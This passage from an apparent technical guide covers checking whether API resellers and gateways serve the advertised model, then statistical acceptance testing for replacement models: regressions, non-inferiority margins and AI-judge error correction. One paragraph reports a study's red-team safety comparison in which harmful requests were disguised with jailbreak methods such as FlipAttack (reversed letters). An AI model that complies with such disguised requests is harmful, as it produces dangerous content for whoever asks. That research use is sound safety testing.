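The share of failing endpoints that serve a substitute depends on how common substitution is, as well as on the test's error rate. Suppose a company checks 1,000 endpoints, 50 of which serve a substitute, using a test with an equal error rate of 7.3 percent. The test catches about 46 of the 50. It also flags 7.3 percent of the 950 endpoints that serve the stated model, which is about 69. Of the 115 or so endpoints that fail, about 40 percent serve a substitute, not 92.7 percent.

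In general, if r is the share of endpoints with a substitute, f the rate of false alarms and m the rate of missed substitutes, then

share of alarms that are real = r(1 − m) / [r(1 − m) + (1 − r)f]

With both error rates at 7.3 percent, the results are:

| Endpoints with a substitute | Alarms that are real | Passing endpoints with a substitute |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 11% | 0.1% |
| 5% | 40% | 0.4% |
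| 20% | 76% | 1.9% |
| 50% | 93% | 7.3% |

A false-alarm rate of 29 percent, as in the comparison between hosts, would make alarms much less reliable. If 5 percent of endpoints served a substitute model and the test caught 95 percent of those, only about one alarm in seven would be real.

Repeating the test helps if the first failure was due to chance. A second independent failure would raise the 40 percent to about 89 percent. But if an honest host failed because it added a system prompt, it will probably fail again, so the deployer also needs a different kind of evidence.

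Parikh's audit of OpenRouter covered 96 endpoints for 13 open-weight models, cost $7.20, and identified 92 endpoints as serving the advertised model. One endpoint listed as Llama 4 Maverick looked like Google's Gemma 4, and Maverick ranked 91st of 94 candidates. When asked for its name three times, the endpoint answered Gemma 4 twice. It also billed 20, 43 and 24 input tokens for three test messages, the same as Gemma's hosts. Maverick's other hosts billed 15, 40 and 21. The provider replied that it was serving Meta's official release but did not address the token counts. The endpoint disappeared from OpenRouter within a week of that reply.

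The other three failures were less clear, so only one of the four is a well-supported case of substitution. An endpoint for Kimi K2.5 looked like the older Kimi K2, but so did other K2.5 hosts once Parikh turned reasoning off, so a setting probably explains it. An endpoint for DeepSeek V4 Flash gave different matches on different days. Mistral's own service for Mistral Small 3.2 may have been running a newer Mistral model or adding a hidden prompt.

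Even one bad endpoint can matter to a deployer that lets OpenRouter choose the host. On the day of the audit, when OpenRouter chose the host, four of ten requests for Llama 4 Maverick returned Gemma's token counts.

A pass means only that the claimed model is the nearest match. Parikh also compared each endpoint with other hosts of the same model, and 18 of the 92 endpoints that passed gave measurably different answers from the other hosts. Since classifiers struggle to recognize quantized copies even when trained to do so, a deployer worried about compression still needs an equality test.

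### Unofficial resellers

Substitution may be much more common among unofficial resellers. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied "shadow APIs", services that resell access to companies' models without documenting where they get it, often in countries the companies don't serve. They followed web addresses in published research code and found 17 such services used in 187 academic papers. Individuals who disclosed no verifiable identity ran 15 of the services, and four of the 17 have since closed.

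Between September and December 2025, the researchers tested eight models on each of three popular services, making 24 endpoints. They used LLMmap with an updated library. It matched all eight official endpoints to the right model, but 11 of the 24 resold ones, or 45.83 percent, came out as something else:

| Advertised model | Service A | Service E | Service H |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o | as advertised | Qwen2.5-7B |
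| GPT-5 | GLM-4-9B | GLM-4-9B | as advertised |
| GPT-5-mini | as advertised | as advertised | GPT-5 |
| Gemini-2.0-flash | Gemini-2.5-flash | Gemini-2.5-flash | as advertised |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | as advertised | as advertised | as advertised |
| Gemini-2.5-pro | as advertised | as advertised | as advertised |
| DeepSeek-Chat | DeepSeek-V3-0324 | as advertised | Gemma-2-9B |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | DeepSeek-Chat | as advertised | DeepSeek-Chat |

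Chance alone is unlikely to explain this many failures. When Zhang and colleagues ran LLMmap on endpoints they controlled, it missed 5 percent of substitutions and wrongly flagged endpoints serving the advertised model 3 percent of the time. At that false-alarm rate, 24 tests would be expected to produce less than one false alarm.

The model names in the table are less reliable than the finding that the models differ from those claimed. In seven of the 11 mismatches, the endpoint matched another model from the same developer, and in two of those seven the matched model was more expensive, which a reseller has no financial reason to supply. The match between GPT-5 and GLM-4-9B is also doubtful. On a competition-level mathematics exam, the two suspect endpoints scored only 2 to 8 percentage points below the official GPT-5. A model with nine billion parameters could hardly come that close. Qwen2.5-7B,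 which is nearly as large, scored 3 percent on the same exam when the researchers ran it themselves. The endpoints were also far from the GLM signature. The resellers may have used a model missing from the library, or run GPT-5 with unusual settings.

A fall in accuracy shows that an endpoint doesn't reproduce the official service, but not why, so Zhang and colleagues don't treat different behavior as proof of substitution. They treat a fingerprint that matches another specific model as evidence consistent with substitution, and they draw no conclusion about the reseller's intent.

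All three services passed the fingerprint check for Gemini-2.5-flash, yet the model's accuracy on MedQA, a set of medical licensing questions, fell from 83.82 percent on Google's service to about 37 percent on each of theirs. On a legal reasoning test it fell by 40 to 43 points. The researchers suggest that the resellers may have served the real model with its reasoning reduced or turned off to save money. Cut-off inputs or altered prompts could also explain the drop. On MedQA, each reseller's answers matched those from Google's service between 49.57 and 49.65 percent of the time. These rates are so close that I suspect a common cause, such as a shared supplier.

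Safety results also differed between the official and resold models. The researchers sent harmful requests disguised by four known jailbreak methods and had an AI judge score the harmfulness of the replies from 0 to 1. With FlipAttack, which reverses the letters of words, the official Gemini-2.5-flash scored 0.90 and the resold versions about 0.67. With requests encoded as strings of letters and digits, GPT-5-mini scored 0.04 through service A and 0.02 through the official service, both very low. A company that tested Gemini's safety through one of these resellers would have underestimated how easily the official model produces harmful answers.

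The researchers found no relationship between a reseller's price and its loss of accuracy. They say this refutes the idea that expensive services are more faithful, but 24 endpoints are too few to show that. The three services were also chosen for their popularity among researchers, so the 45.83 percent failure rate isn't an estimate for resellers in general, let alone for authorized cloud platforms.

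### Gateways that change more than the model

*Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways* (Lin, Wan and colleagues, 2026) tests ten commercial gateways, which sell access to several developers' models through one account. Its tool, GateScope, sends 55 questions on mathematics, science, geography and recent events. It requests the reasoning steps and the answer in a fixed format, then classifies each reply by features such as correctness, length and number of steps.

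On the official services, GateScope classified 97 percent of GPT-5's replies as GPT-5. Among the nine gateways that offered the model, the share ranged from 13 to 97 percent. For GPT-4o, the share was 98 percent on the official services and ranged from 47 to 95 percent among the ten gateways.

A score of 13 percent doesn't mean that the gateway sent 87 percent of requests to another model. Lin and colleagues checked the classifiers' accuracy only on the developers' own services. A gateway that uses the requested model but adds a prompt or limits the length of answers could change the features that GateScope measures. The lowest scores are still a strong reason to investigate, particularly since other gateways came close to the official results.

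GateScope also tests for problems that a fingerprint would miss. In one test, the user states a preference early in a 25-turn conversation, changes it midway, and later asks the model to recall it. The official GPT-4o passed all three memory checks in all five conversations. The model served by one gateway passed the first check three times, the second once and the third twice. The gateway may have switched models or dropped earlier parts of the conversation to save tokens. Either would damage a customer-service product that relies on long conversations.

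Response times also varied widely, but the researchers treat this only as supporting evidence because network delays and heavy traffic also cause such variation. The billing results are easier to interpret. For GPT-4o, eight gateways charged what their published prices and reported token counts implied, one charged 7.6 percent more, and one charged 62.8 percent more. A deployer can run the same check on its own invoices.

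## What average scores hide when one version replaces another

A fingerprint can confirm that a deployer has received the new version of a model, but the deployer also needs to know whether that version does its work as well as the old one. The usual evidence is an average score on a benchmark. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, gave 3,000 multiple-choice questions from the exam MMLU-Pro to the open-weight model Qwen2.5-7B and its successor, Qwen3-8B. Accuracy rose by 2.1 percentage points, from 41.5 to 43.6 percent. There was much more movement underneath:

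| | Qwen3 right | Qwen3 wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 right | 880 | 365 | 1,245 |
| Qwen2.5 wrong | 428 | 1,327 | 1,755 |
| Total | 1,308 | 1,692 | 3,000 |

The successor correctly answered 428 questions that the earlier version had missed, but it missed 365 that the earlier version had answered correctly. The average shows only the net gain of 63. (The 428 is calculated from the rounded gain of 2.1 points, so it could be off by one.)

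An *item-level regression* is a test item that the old model answered reliably better than the new one. When testers have only one answer from each model, they call a change from right to wrong a *negative flip*. The 365 flips here are 12.2 percent of all the questions, but 29.3 percent of the ones Qwen2.5 answered correctly. Papers use both kinds of percentage, so readers have to check which one a figure refers to.

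The arithmetic is simple:

change in average = share of items gained − share of items lost

Here that is 14.3 − 12.2 = 2.1. The two averages would be the same if the new model had kept all 1,245 of the old model's right answers, or if it had lost all of them and gained 1,308 others. Averages near 100 percent can hide fewer losses. If accuracy rises from 95 to 97 percent, the new model got only 3 percent of the items wrong, so it can have lost at most 3 percent.

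Two models can get the same score while answering different questions correctly. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, collected 1,707 published comparisons between a compressed model and its original. The scores matched exactly in 145 of these, but in the median matching case, 7.2 percent of the items had changed between right and wrong. In the most extreme case, a test of 198 questions, the compressed model missed 34 that the original had answered correctly and correctly answered 34 that the original had missed. Exact ties are more likely on small tests like this one.

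### Fifty runs per question

Some flips happen by chance. If a model answers a question correctly half the time, then a quarter of the time it will get the question right on one run and wrong on the next, even though the model hasn't changed. A tester has to ask each question repeatedly to find out which losses are real.

Xu and Wu (2026), in *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, did this for three successive OpenAI models, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. They used 500 graduate-level questions from SuperGPQA, 100 olympiad mathematics problems from Omni-MATH hard, and 300 prompts from IFBench, which tests whether a model follows exact instructions about its output. They sent each of the 900 items to each model 50 times in July and August 2026, changing nothing in the request except the model's name. For each pair of versions they then took four steps:

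1. They counted each version's right answers to an item and applied Fisher's exact test, which calculates how often chance alone would produce so large a gap. If the old version is right 45 times out of 50 and the new one 30 times, the p-value is about 0.001.
2. They corrected for testing many items at once. At the 5 percent level, 500 separate tests could raise up to 25 false alarms. The Benjamini–Hochberg method sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest k for which the k-th is at most 0.05 × k/m, and accepts the first k. On average, no more than 5 percent of the accepted items should then be false alarms.
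3. They ignored any change smaller than 20 percentage points, or 10 answers out of 50.
4. They shuffled the version labels on each item's 100 answers and repeated the whole procedure 1,000 times, to see how many "reliable" changes it would find when there were none.

An item that falls from 40 right answers to 30 changes enough to pass the third step, but its p-value is about 0.05. If 60 of 500 items qualify, the cutoff in the second step is 0.006, so this item would not qualify. The procedure is strict, and in every comparison at least 95 percent of the shuffles produced no reliable changes.

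With the real labels, many items reliably improved or regressed. The table gives their share and the change in average accuracy in percentage points.

| Move | Benchmark | Change in average | Improved | Regressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 | SuperGPQA | +2.3 | 8.2% | 5.0% |
| | Omni-MATH hard | +7.3 | 17.0% | 6.0% |
| | IFBench | +1.9 | 11.3% | 8.3% |
| GPT-5.5 to Sol | SuperGPQA | +1.4 | 7.6% | 4.4% |
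| | Omni-MATH hard | −4.1 | 9.0% | 15.0% |
| | IFBench | −3.9 | 6.7% | 13.3% |
| GPT-5.4 to Sol | SuperGPQA | +3.8 | 10.8% | 4.8% |
| | Omni-MATH hard | +3.2 | 10.0% | 5.0% |
| | IFBench | −2.0 | 10.7% | 13.3% |

All nine comparisons contain both improvements and regressions. A deployer choosing by average score would have favored GPT-5.5 for mathematics, where it gained 7.3 points, but it did reliably worse than the earlier version on 6 of the 100 problems. With so few problems, the true rate of such regressions on similar problems could be anywhere from about 2 to 13 percent. Most items did not change much, and Xu and Wu could rule out a 20-point change for 54 to 80 percent of items, depending on the comparison. Another 8 to 25 percent were inconclusive and may include further regressions.

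Losses can also be concentrated in one subject. From GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, accuracy on SuperGPQA's 57 medical questions fell by 3.2 points while the overall score rose by 2.3. Each question was run 50 times, so the drop is fairly certain for those 57 questions, but not for medical questions in general. Sol then scored 3 points above GPT-5.4 on the same questions. Accuracy on the four military-science questions changed even more, falling 27.5 points and then rising 16, but a deployer can conclude almost nothing from a subgroup that small.

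Averages hide changes in cost in the same way. From GPT-5.5 to Sol, the median IFBench request grew by 13 percent, from 992 to 1,118 tokens, but the 95th percentile grew by 68 percent, from 3,339 to 5,613. Xu and Wu cite a public post by OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux, who said that before Sol's launch the team had focused on average and median usage and missed cases where usage was much higher.

### Questions that can show a change

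Xu and Wu measured these regression rates on benchmarks chosen to be neither trivial nor impossible for the models. They screened 11 candidates by drawing 30 items from each and running every item ten times on all three models. They called an item informative if at least one model answered it correctly between 10 and 90 percent of the time, and required at least 35 percent of a benchmark's items to be informative.

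Several of the best-known benchmarks fell below the threshold. Only 8 of 30 items qualified from GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, and 8 of 30 from IFEval, an older test of instruction following. MMLU-Pro had 2 of 30. Omni-MATH hard had 21, IFBench 17 and SuperGPQA 13. These shares are rough because each is based on 30 items, so GPQA Diamond's true share could be above the threshold. The result for MMLU-Pro is clearer. If nearly every item is one that all three models always get right or always get wrong, a stable score is weak evidence that an upgrade is safe.

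The screening rule doesn't count the worst regression possible on a single question, where one version always gets it right and the next always gets it wrong. A deployer screening its own test questions should keep any question on which the two models differ, as well as any on which either model is inconsistent.

Because of the selection, the 4 to 15 percent range also can't be used to predict regressions in an ordinary product. A service whose customers mostly ask easy questions would probably see fewer, and one that works at the limit of the model's ability could see more.

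### Right answer, wrong format

IFBench's official scoring program marks each answer in two ways. *Strict scoring* checks the answer exactly as the model wrote it. *Loose scoring* first applies a fixed set of clean-up rules to the formatting and then makes the same checks. The choice decides whether Sol looks worse than its predecessor:

| | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict score | 62.8% | 64.6% | 60.7% |
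| Loose score | 69.1% | 69.7% | 69.7% |

The strict score fell by 3.9 points from GPT-5.5 to Sol, while the loose score fell by 0.04. Out of 15,000 answers, the number that failed only on format rose from 771 to 1,352, while the number that were wrong in substance rose only from 4,528 to 4,534. The loose score is also an average, so it could have stayed nearly flat because gains on some answers offset losses on others.

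The strict score is the relevant one for software that reads the model's answers. A format change that a person would not mind can stop a program from working, as GPT-4's formatting marks did in June 2023. Xu and Wu therefore count a reply that the software can't read as a failure.

The loose score helps the deployer decide how to respond to a drop in the strict score. If only the strict score has fallen, the deployer can probably recover most of the loss by cleaning up replies before its software reads them, or by adding examples to the prompt as Verint did. If both have fallen, cleaning up the format won't be enough. The scoring rule can matter more than the choice of model. When Singh changed only the rule for extracting the final answer from one model's replies to GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the model's measured accuracy rose from 23.2 to 56.6 percent.

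### What a single run misses

Most deployers can't afford to run every item 50 times, and many run each item just once. To see what one run would have shown, Xu and Wu drew one answer at random from each item's 50. Across the nine comparisons there were 202 reliable regressions. The single answers went from right to wrong in 87 of them, stayed the same in 105, and went from wrong to right in 10. Only about half of the 175 right-to-wrong flips were reliable regressions. Of the rest, 54 were inconclusive, 26 came from items with no meaningful change, and 8 came from items that had improved.

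Cacioli (2026), in *Beyond the Mean*, found something similar in smaller open-weight models, using 2,000 MMLU-Pro questions and ten runs per question at a temperature of 0.7. The study borrows the Reliable Change Index from clinical psychology, where it helps to judge whether a patient's score has moved by more than measurement error:

RCI = (new accuracy − old accuracy) / standard error of the difference

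An index beyond 1.96 in either direction counts as a reliable change. For the move from Llama 3 8B to Llama 3.1 8B, the standard error was 0.085, so an item's score had to change by at least two answers in ten to count. A single run at temperature zero missed 179 of the 425 items that had reliably changed, or 42 percent. It flagged 329 items as changed, but 83 of those, or 25 percent, had not reliably changed. The abstract mistakenly describes this as 25 percent of unchanged items being wrongly flagged. The correct figure is about 5 percent, since roughly 1,570 items had not reliably changed.

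The 42 percent also depends on how the deployer runs the model. If the rate of correct answers on an item falls from nine in ten to six in ten, the most probable answer may still be right, and a product that runs at temperature zero could keep giving it. In that case, the single run hasn't missed any change that the product's customers would see.

Cacioli's evidence that the changes exceed chance is weaker than Xu and Wu's. The paper gives two totals for the changed Llama items, 426 and 591. Its shuffling test also seems to have randomized only the direction of each item's change. Its limits for chance, 229 items for Llama and 299 for a similar move from Qwen2.5 to Qwen3, are almost exactly what coin flips over 426 and 560 changed items would produce. Such a test can't show whether the items changed at all. Noise is still a poor explanation for the Qwen results, because at least half of the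 changed items moved by at least nine answers in ten. Average accuracy rose in both families, but it fell in physics for Llama and in law for Qwen.

### Predicting which answers will get worse

If a company could tell which requests the new model was likely to get wrong, it could send them to a person or back to the old model. Sheng and Lu looked for a way to predict these errors in five updates to open-weight models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They used six benchmarks, two each for multiple-choice questions, mathematics and programming.

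The simplest candidate signal was the new model's confidence, the probability it gives to its own answer. Another was *likelihood drift*, which measures how much more probable the new model's answer is under the new model than under the old one. Confidence worked best on multiple-choice questions and simpler mathematics, while likelihood drift and related measures more often helped with code and harder mathematics. The best signal also varied from one update to the next, even within one kind of task.

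The good results also depend on information that a deployer rarely has. On MMLU-Pro, confidence reached an AUC of 0.82 to 0.85, where 0.5 is guessing, but only among questions that the old model had answered correctly. In live use, nobody knows which questions those are. On the full set of questions, the AUC fell to 0.59 to 0.63.

Black-box access rules out most of these signals. An endpoint that returns logprobs gives some measure of confidence, but measuring likelihood drift requires each model to score text that the other wrote. A deployer who sees only the output text can run both models on the same requests while both are available and have people review the disagreements. When a question has one right answer, the disagreements include every negative flip, along with many harmless changes.

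Sheng and Lu also simulated sending the riskiest 10 percent of requests back to the old model. In the three cases they report, overall accuracy changed by −0.3, 0.0 and +1.8 points. The last was a gain of three problems on a test of 164, and the researchers had chosen the signals after seeing the results. Sending requests back fixes some of the new model's errors but also loses answers that only the new model gets right. A company can no longer do this once the provider retires the old model.

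### When the answers are measurements

Some organizations use a model to grade documents or label data, and draw conclusions from thousands of its answers. Replacing the model can change those conclusions, even if nobody reads the answers individually.

Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026), in *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, compared successive models' grades of how relevant a passage was to a search query with human grades. With one fixed prompt, replacing GPT-4o Mini with GPT-5 Mini turned 28.0 percent of all judgments from right to wrong, which was almost half of those GPT-4o Mini had got right. With a different prompt, based on a list of questions, the same replacement raised the average score but still turned 11.5 percent of judgments from right to wrong. Small updates lost far fewer correct judgments. Moving from Gemini 3.7 Flash to 3.8 Flash with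 the first prompt turned 2.3 percent from right to wrong, and some of that may be ordinary variation between runs.

Replacing the model can also change the results of research on jobs. Economists often estimate a job's exposure to AI by having a model rate a standard list of work tasks. In *How (un)Stable Are LLM Occupational Exposure Scores?*, a working paper from the US National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), Yin, Vu and Persico (2026) repeated the leading method with three newer models. The rubric, task descriptions and data processing stayed the same, according to Northwestern University's *Should AI Be Measuring AI?*. Average exposure ranged from 14 to 51 percent, and the models agreed on as few as 57 percent of the task labels.

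The researchers then used the scores to estimate how AI exposure related to employment in US counties. One model's ratings gave a statistically significant negative relationship, and another's gave a positive one that was not significant. Yin writes in *Workers deserve more honest estimates of AI job risk* (IZA World of Labor, 2026) that the conclusions "reversed", which is a little strong because the positive estimate is compatible with no effect. But of two governments each relying on one of these models, only the one using the first would have seen evidence of job losses.

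The NBER comparison is mostly between models from different developers, but a successor from the same developer can change the results as much. According to the Financial Times' *Who decides which jobs AI will take?*, GPT-4 rated economists 10 percent exposed to AI, while GPT-5 rated them just over 50 percent exposed. *Nine Raters, One Index* (Henseke, Davies and colleagues, 2025, since updated with newer models) found that ratings differed as much between versions from one developer as between models from different developers. The share of British jobs rated highly exposed ranged from 0.1 to 38 percent across nine models. The models ranked the jobs more consistently, with rank correlations from 0.74 to 0.92.

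Whether the disagreement matters depends on how the ratings are used. With all nine models' ratings, Henseke and colleagues found that pay in more exposed occupations had fallen relative to pay in others since 2022. Their result for job vacancies varied by model. After they allowed for remote work, seven models' ratings gave a significant positive relationship and two gave a small negative one. Some measures hardly depend on the model. *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (2026) scored occupations on a different question, how feasible it is to train AI on their tasks, and three models' scores correlated at about 0.97 with one another.

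Exposure ratings have no answer key, so nobody can count regressions in them. A deployer that uses these ratings can instead run its whole analysis with both models and check whether the conclusion changes.

### When losses are acceptable

A company might reasonably reply that it doesn't care which questions the new model gets wrong, as long as it gets fewer wrong overall. This is correct under certain conditions. Let f_i be how often a request like item i arrives, c_i the cost of a wrong answer to it, and p_i and q_i the chances that the old and new models answer it correctly. Then

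expected saving per request = Σ_i f_i × c_i × (q_i − p_i)

If every error costs the same and the test items match the company's traffic, the money saved by switching is proportional to the rise in average accuracy, and regressions matter only through their effect on that average. Suppose the new model fixes 100 answers in every 1,000 and breaks 80, and each error costs $5. The company saves $100 per 1,000 answers and should switch.

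Keeping the old model also means giving up the new one's gains. In the study of relevance judgments, moving from Llama 3 to Llama 3.1 lost 6.7 percent of the judgments, but moving back lost 21.8 percent. Whenever the newer model has the higher average score, going back must lose more than going forward.

The argument fails when some errors cost more than others. If the 100 answers the new version fixed were about opening hours, where an error costs $1, and the 80 it broke were about refunds, where an error costs $20, the company saves $100 and loses $1,600. The argument also fails when the losses fall on a few users. A hospital that uses the model only for medical questions doesn't benefit from better answers to history questions.

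A new model can make fewer errors than the old one and still do more harm, because the company's checks were designed for the old model's errors. For example, staff may check billing answers because the old model was bad at them. If the new model is good at billing but worse at delivery questions, its delivery errors will reach customers unchecked. And where one program passes the model's answer to another, a single badly formatted reply can stop every later step.

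A deployer could set a limit on regressions as well as a minimum average. Developers have tried this in training. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) describes earlier work that kept the rate of negative flips at zero or below a fixed cap. For a deployer, allowing no regressions on any item would be impractical, since that rule would have rejected all three moves that Xu and Wu measured. The rule makes more sense for the few items where a wrong answer would do serious harm.

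## Designing an acceptance test for a replacement model

An acceptance test is a procedure for deciding whether a replacement model is good enough to use. The deployer samples real requests, defines what counts as a failure, and sets the largest loss of quality it will accept. It then runs both models on the same requests and compares each pair of answers. If the new model passes, the deployer runs both in parallel on live traffic and keeps the ability to switch back to the old one. Only 4.5 percent of the migration messages that Kim studied mentioned an evaluation, so even a rough version of this test may be more than most projects do.

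### Choosing cases and defining failure

A random sample of the product's recent requests is a good starting point, because the average score on it estimates the average over all requests. But it will contain few rare but important requests. If refund questions make up 2 percent of traffic, 1,000 random requests will include only about 20. The company can test 200 instead and give each a tenth of the normal weight in the overall score.

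Several requests from one conversation are worth less than the same number of unrelated requests, because a model that misunderstands a customer once may get the next few answers wrong too. If each conversation supplies m requests, and ρ is the correlation between results within a conversation, then n requests are worth about

n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

unrelated ones. With five requests per conversation and a correlation of 0.2, 1,000 requests are worth about 556. *Beyond Point Estimates* (2026) develops non-inferiority tests for clustered data like these.

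An accurate answer can still be a failure if the model should have declined the question. *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software* (Zhou, 2026) describes assistants in clinical-research software that should only answer questions about the software. Such an assistant has to decline a request for treatment advice, even if its advice would be good. Zhou recommends separate test cases for each kind of risk, including privacy leaks, bias and deliberate misuse.

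Graders also need rules for borderline answers. At Verint, Casey and colleagues had three people grade an answer about the benefits a person could claim after voluntary redundancy. The model had named two of the four benefits in its source text. Two graders marked the answer correct and one marked it incomplete. The team first tried counting an omission as an error only if it would cause the customer a problem, but this left too many cases unclear. It then decided that when a question asks for a list, an answer that leaves out any item is wrong.

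*Test Before You Deploy* (2026) calls a written set of such requirements a production contract and proposes blocking any model update that breaches it. The researchers have tried this only on a small scale, generating each answer manually through Claude's web interface.

### Setting the margin

A non-inferiority test needs a margin δ, the largest loss the deployer will accept:

Null hypothesis: new accuracy ≤ old accuracy − δ
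Alternative: new accuracy > old accuracy − δ

As in an equivalence test, a small sample makes passing harder, but here an improvement of any size passes.

The margin should depend on what errors cost. Suppose a product handles 100,000 requests a month, a wrong answer costs $5, and the new model would save $12,000 a month in fees. Each percentage point of lost accuracy means 1,000 more wrong answers a month, which cost $5,000. The savings therefore cover a loss of up to 2.4 points, and a cautious deployer might set the margin at 2. If the provider is about to retire the old model, the deployer can't keep it when the new one fails the test. It can try another candidate, or have staff check the new model's answers until it finds a better one.

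The deployer has to fix the margin and the statistical method before seeing the results. *Choosing Quantized Code LLMs by File Size and Energy per Solved Task* (2026) compares four-bit models with higher-precision versions on 542 programming tasks. The researchers acknowledge that they chose their 3-point margin after seeing the data. For the models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, one standard method gave a p-value of 0.051 and another gave 0.041, so a researcher who chose the method afterward could have decided whether the result was significant at the 5 percent level.

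Small losses can also add up. A deployer that replaces its model every year and accepts a loss of up to 2 points each time could lose 10 points in five years without failing a test. If it keeps the first model's graded answers, it can compare every later model with the first one as well.

### Comparing pairs of answers

Suppose a deployer runs both models on 1,000 independent cases and gets these results:

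| | New model right | New model wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model right | 840 | 60 | 900 |
| Old model wrong | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Total | 890 | 110 | 1,000 |

Only the 110 cases where the models disagree affect the difference. Write b for the 60 that only the old model got right, c for the 50 that only the new model got right, and N for the number of cases. Then

difference d = (c − b) / N = −1.0 point
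standard error = √{[(b + c)/N − d²] / N} = 1.05 points
one-sided 95% lower bound = d − 1.645 × standard error = −2.7 points

The new model passes the test with a 3-point margin, because the data rule out a loss that large at the 5 percent level, but it fails with a 2-point margin.

Pairing makes the test more precise because both models are tested on the same mix of easy and hard cases. If the deployer had given each model a different set of 1,000 requests and got the same totals, the standard error would have been 1.37 points and the lower bound −3.3, so the new model would have failed the 3-point margin too.

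McNemar's test, the usual test for paired results, assumes that the two models are equally accurate, so each disagreement is equally likely to favor either one. Under that assumption, a split at least as uneven as 60 to 50 would occur about 39 percent of the time, so the difference is not statistically significant. This does not show that the models are equivalent, because the data are compatible with a loss of more than 2 points. With only 100 cases and a split of six to five, the difference would also not be significant, and the lower bound would be −6.5 points.

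A failed non-inferiority test doesn't show that the new model is worse, either. With 1,000 cases and disagreement on 11 percent of them, an equally accurate model would fail the 2-point margin about 40 percent of the time. To give such a model an 80 percent chance of passing, the deployer needs

N ≈ (1.645 + 0.84)² × D / δ²

cases, where D is the share on which the models disagree. If the new model is truly 1 point worse, it has less room to spare, and δ − 0.01 replaces δ in the formula. With D at 11 percent, the results are:

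| Margin | Cases needed if the models are equal | Cases needed if the new one is 1 point worse |
|---|---|---|
| 3 points | 760 | 1,700 |
| 2 points | 1,700 | 6,800 |
| 1 point | 6,800 | cannot reliably pass |

Halving the margin quadruples the number of cases required. Most deployers can't grade 6,800 answers from each model by hand, so a 1-point margin usually requires automatic grading.

### Detecting very small losses

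Public benchmarks provide enough graded questions to detect much smaller losses. In *When LLMs get significantly worse* (2026), Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues at Amazon use a one-sided McNemar's test to check whether compressing a model has made it less accurate. They ran Llama and Mistral models on six benchmarks with up to 25,282 questions in total.

Llama-3.1 8B was first run again without compression, in some cases with different software or chips. Between 1.3 and 2.8 percent of the scores changed between right and wrong, but the test found no loss of accuracy. In an eight-bit version, 8.7 percent of the scores changed, again with no detected loss. Another version kept the original weights but stored some intermediate results at eight bits. In that version, 9.0 percent of the scores changed and accuracy fell by 0.8 points. The chance of a loss that large between equally accurate models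 is about 1 in 60,000. These last two versions changed nearly the same share of scores, so counting changes would not have shown which one lost accuracy.

The smallest loss the researchers highlight is 0.3 points, for Llama-3.3 70B on 20,282 questions. They overstate the evidence when they say the method can "confidently" attribute such a loss to real degradation. They combined the benchmarks in three ways and flagged a model if any of the three p-values was below 0.05, a rule that could raise the false-alarm rate to as much as 15 percent. For this model, the p-values were 0.025, 0.046 and 0.076.

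Even if that loss is real, it may not matter. The standard error was 0.14 points, so the data rule out a loss of more than about 0.5 points at the 5 percent level, and the model would easily pass a test with a 1-point margin. Kübler and colleagues note that a slightly less accurate model can still be worth using if it is faster or cheaper.

The researchers also shortened the test. They ran the original model ten times on 12,032 exam questions with a little randomness and dropped the 5,604 on which its score never changed. The remaining questions still included 86 percent of those whose score changed in a four-bit copy. This method suits compressed copies, which resemble the original. It would be risky for a successor, because the new model could fail questions that the old one always gets right. Dropping questions also inflates the difference in percentage points, so the deployer would have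 to calculate it using the original number of questions.

### How Verint chose its replacement

Verint had far fewer test cases when it replaced Claude 3 Haiku. It took 200 questions from each of two public datasets, HotpotQA and SQuAD, and added an internal set of customer-service questions. The paper gives the internal set's size as 51, although its percentages imply 94. The selection went as follows:

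1. Verint started with 11 models that had passed its internal review of privacy, licensing, cost and other risks.
2. It rejected OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B and 120B for their broken XML.
3. It compared each model's correct answers and "I don't know" replies with Claude 3 Haiku's, and rejected Nova Micro, Nova Lite and Gemma 3 27B.
4. It rejected Claude 3.5 Sonnet for being slow, with median response times of 1.7 to 1.9 seconds against 1.1 to 1.2 for the old model. It also ruled out Qwen3-32B's reasoning mode, which broke the style rules more often.
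5. It chose among the remaining five models by price, region and features.

Claude 4.5 Haiku had the largest estimated gain on the internal set, 12.8 points, compared with 9.8 for Qwen3-32B. Verint still made Qwen3-32B its main model, with Nova 2 Lite for files, because Qwen3-32B was cheaper and available in more of the regions Verint serves.

The third step of Verint's published procedure rejects a model if its correctness has measurably fallen, but in practice Verint required evidence of improvement. On the internal set, Nova Lite's estimated change was +0.7 points, with a 90 percent interval from −4.8 to 6.4, and Gemma 3's result was almost the same. The lower end of a 90 percent interval is a one-sided 95 percent lower bound, so on Verint's figures both models would have passed a 5-point margin. Nova Lite might have failed anyway, because its "I don't know" rate on HotpotQA was nearly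 twice the old model's. Casey and colleagues acknowledge that the small test sets may have led them to reject some models unnecessarily.

### Correcting for the judge's mistakes

Verint used an AI judge, Claude 4 Sonnet, to grade most of the answers. To measure the judge's accuracy, people graded a sample of the same answers without seeing its verdicts. On the internal set, the judge accepted an estimated 90.5 percent of correct answers (its *true-positive rate*, or TPR) and an estimated 37.5 percent of wrong answers (its *false-positive rate*, or FPR). The FPR is very uncertain, with a 90 percent interval of 19 to 58 percent, because the sample contained only 14 wrong answers, of which the judge accepted five.

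A judge like this makes two models look more alike than they are. The share of answers that it accepts is

observed rate = true rate × TPR + (1 − true rate) × FPR

and solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (observed rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

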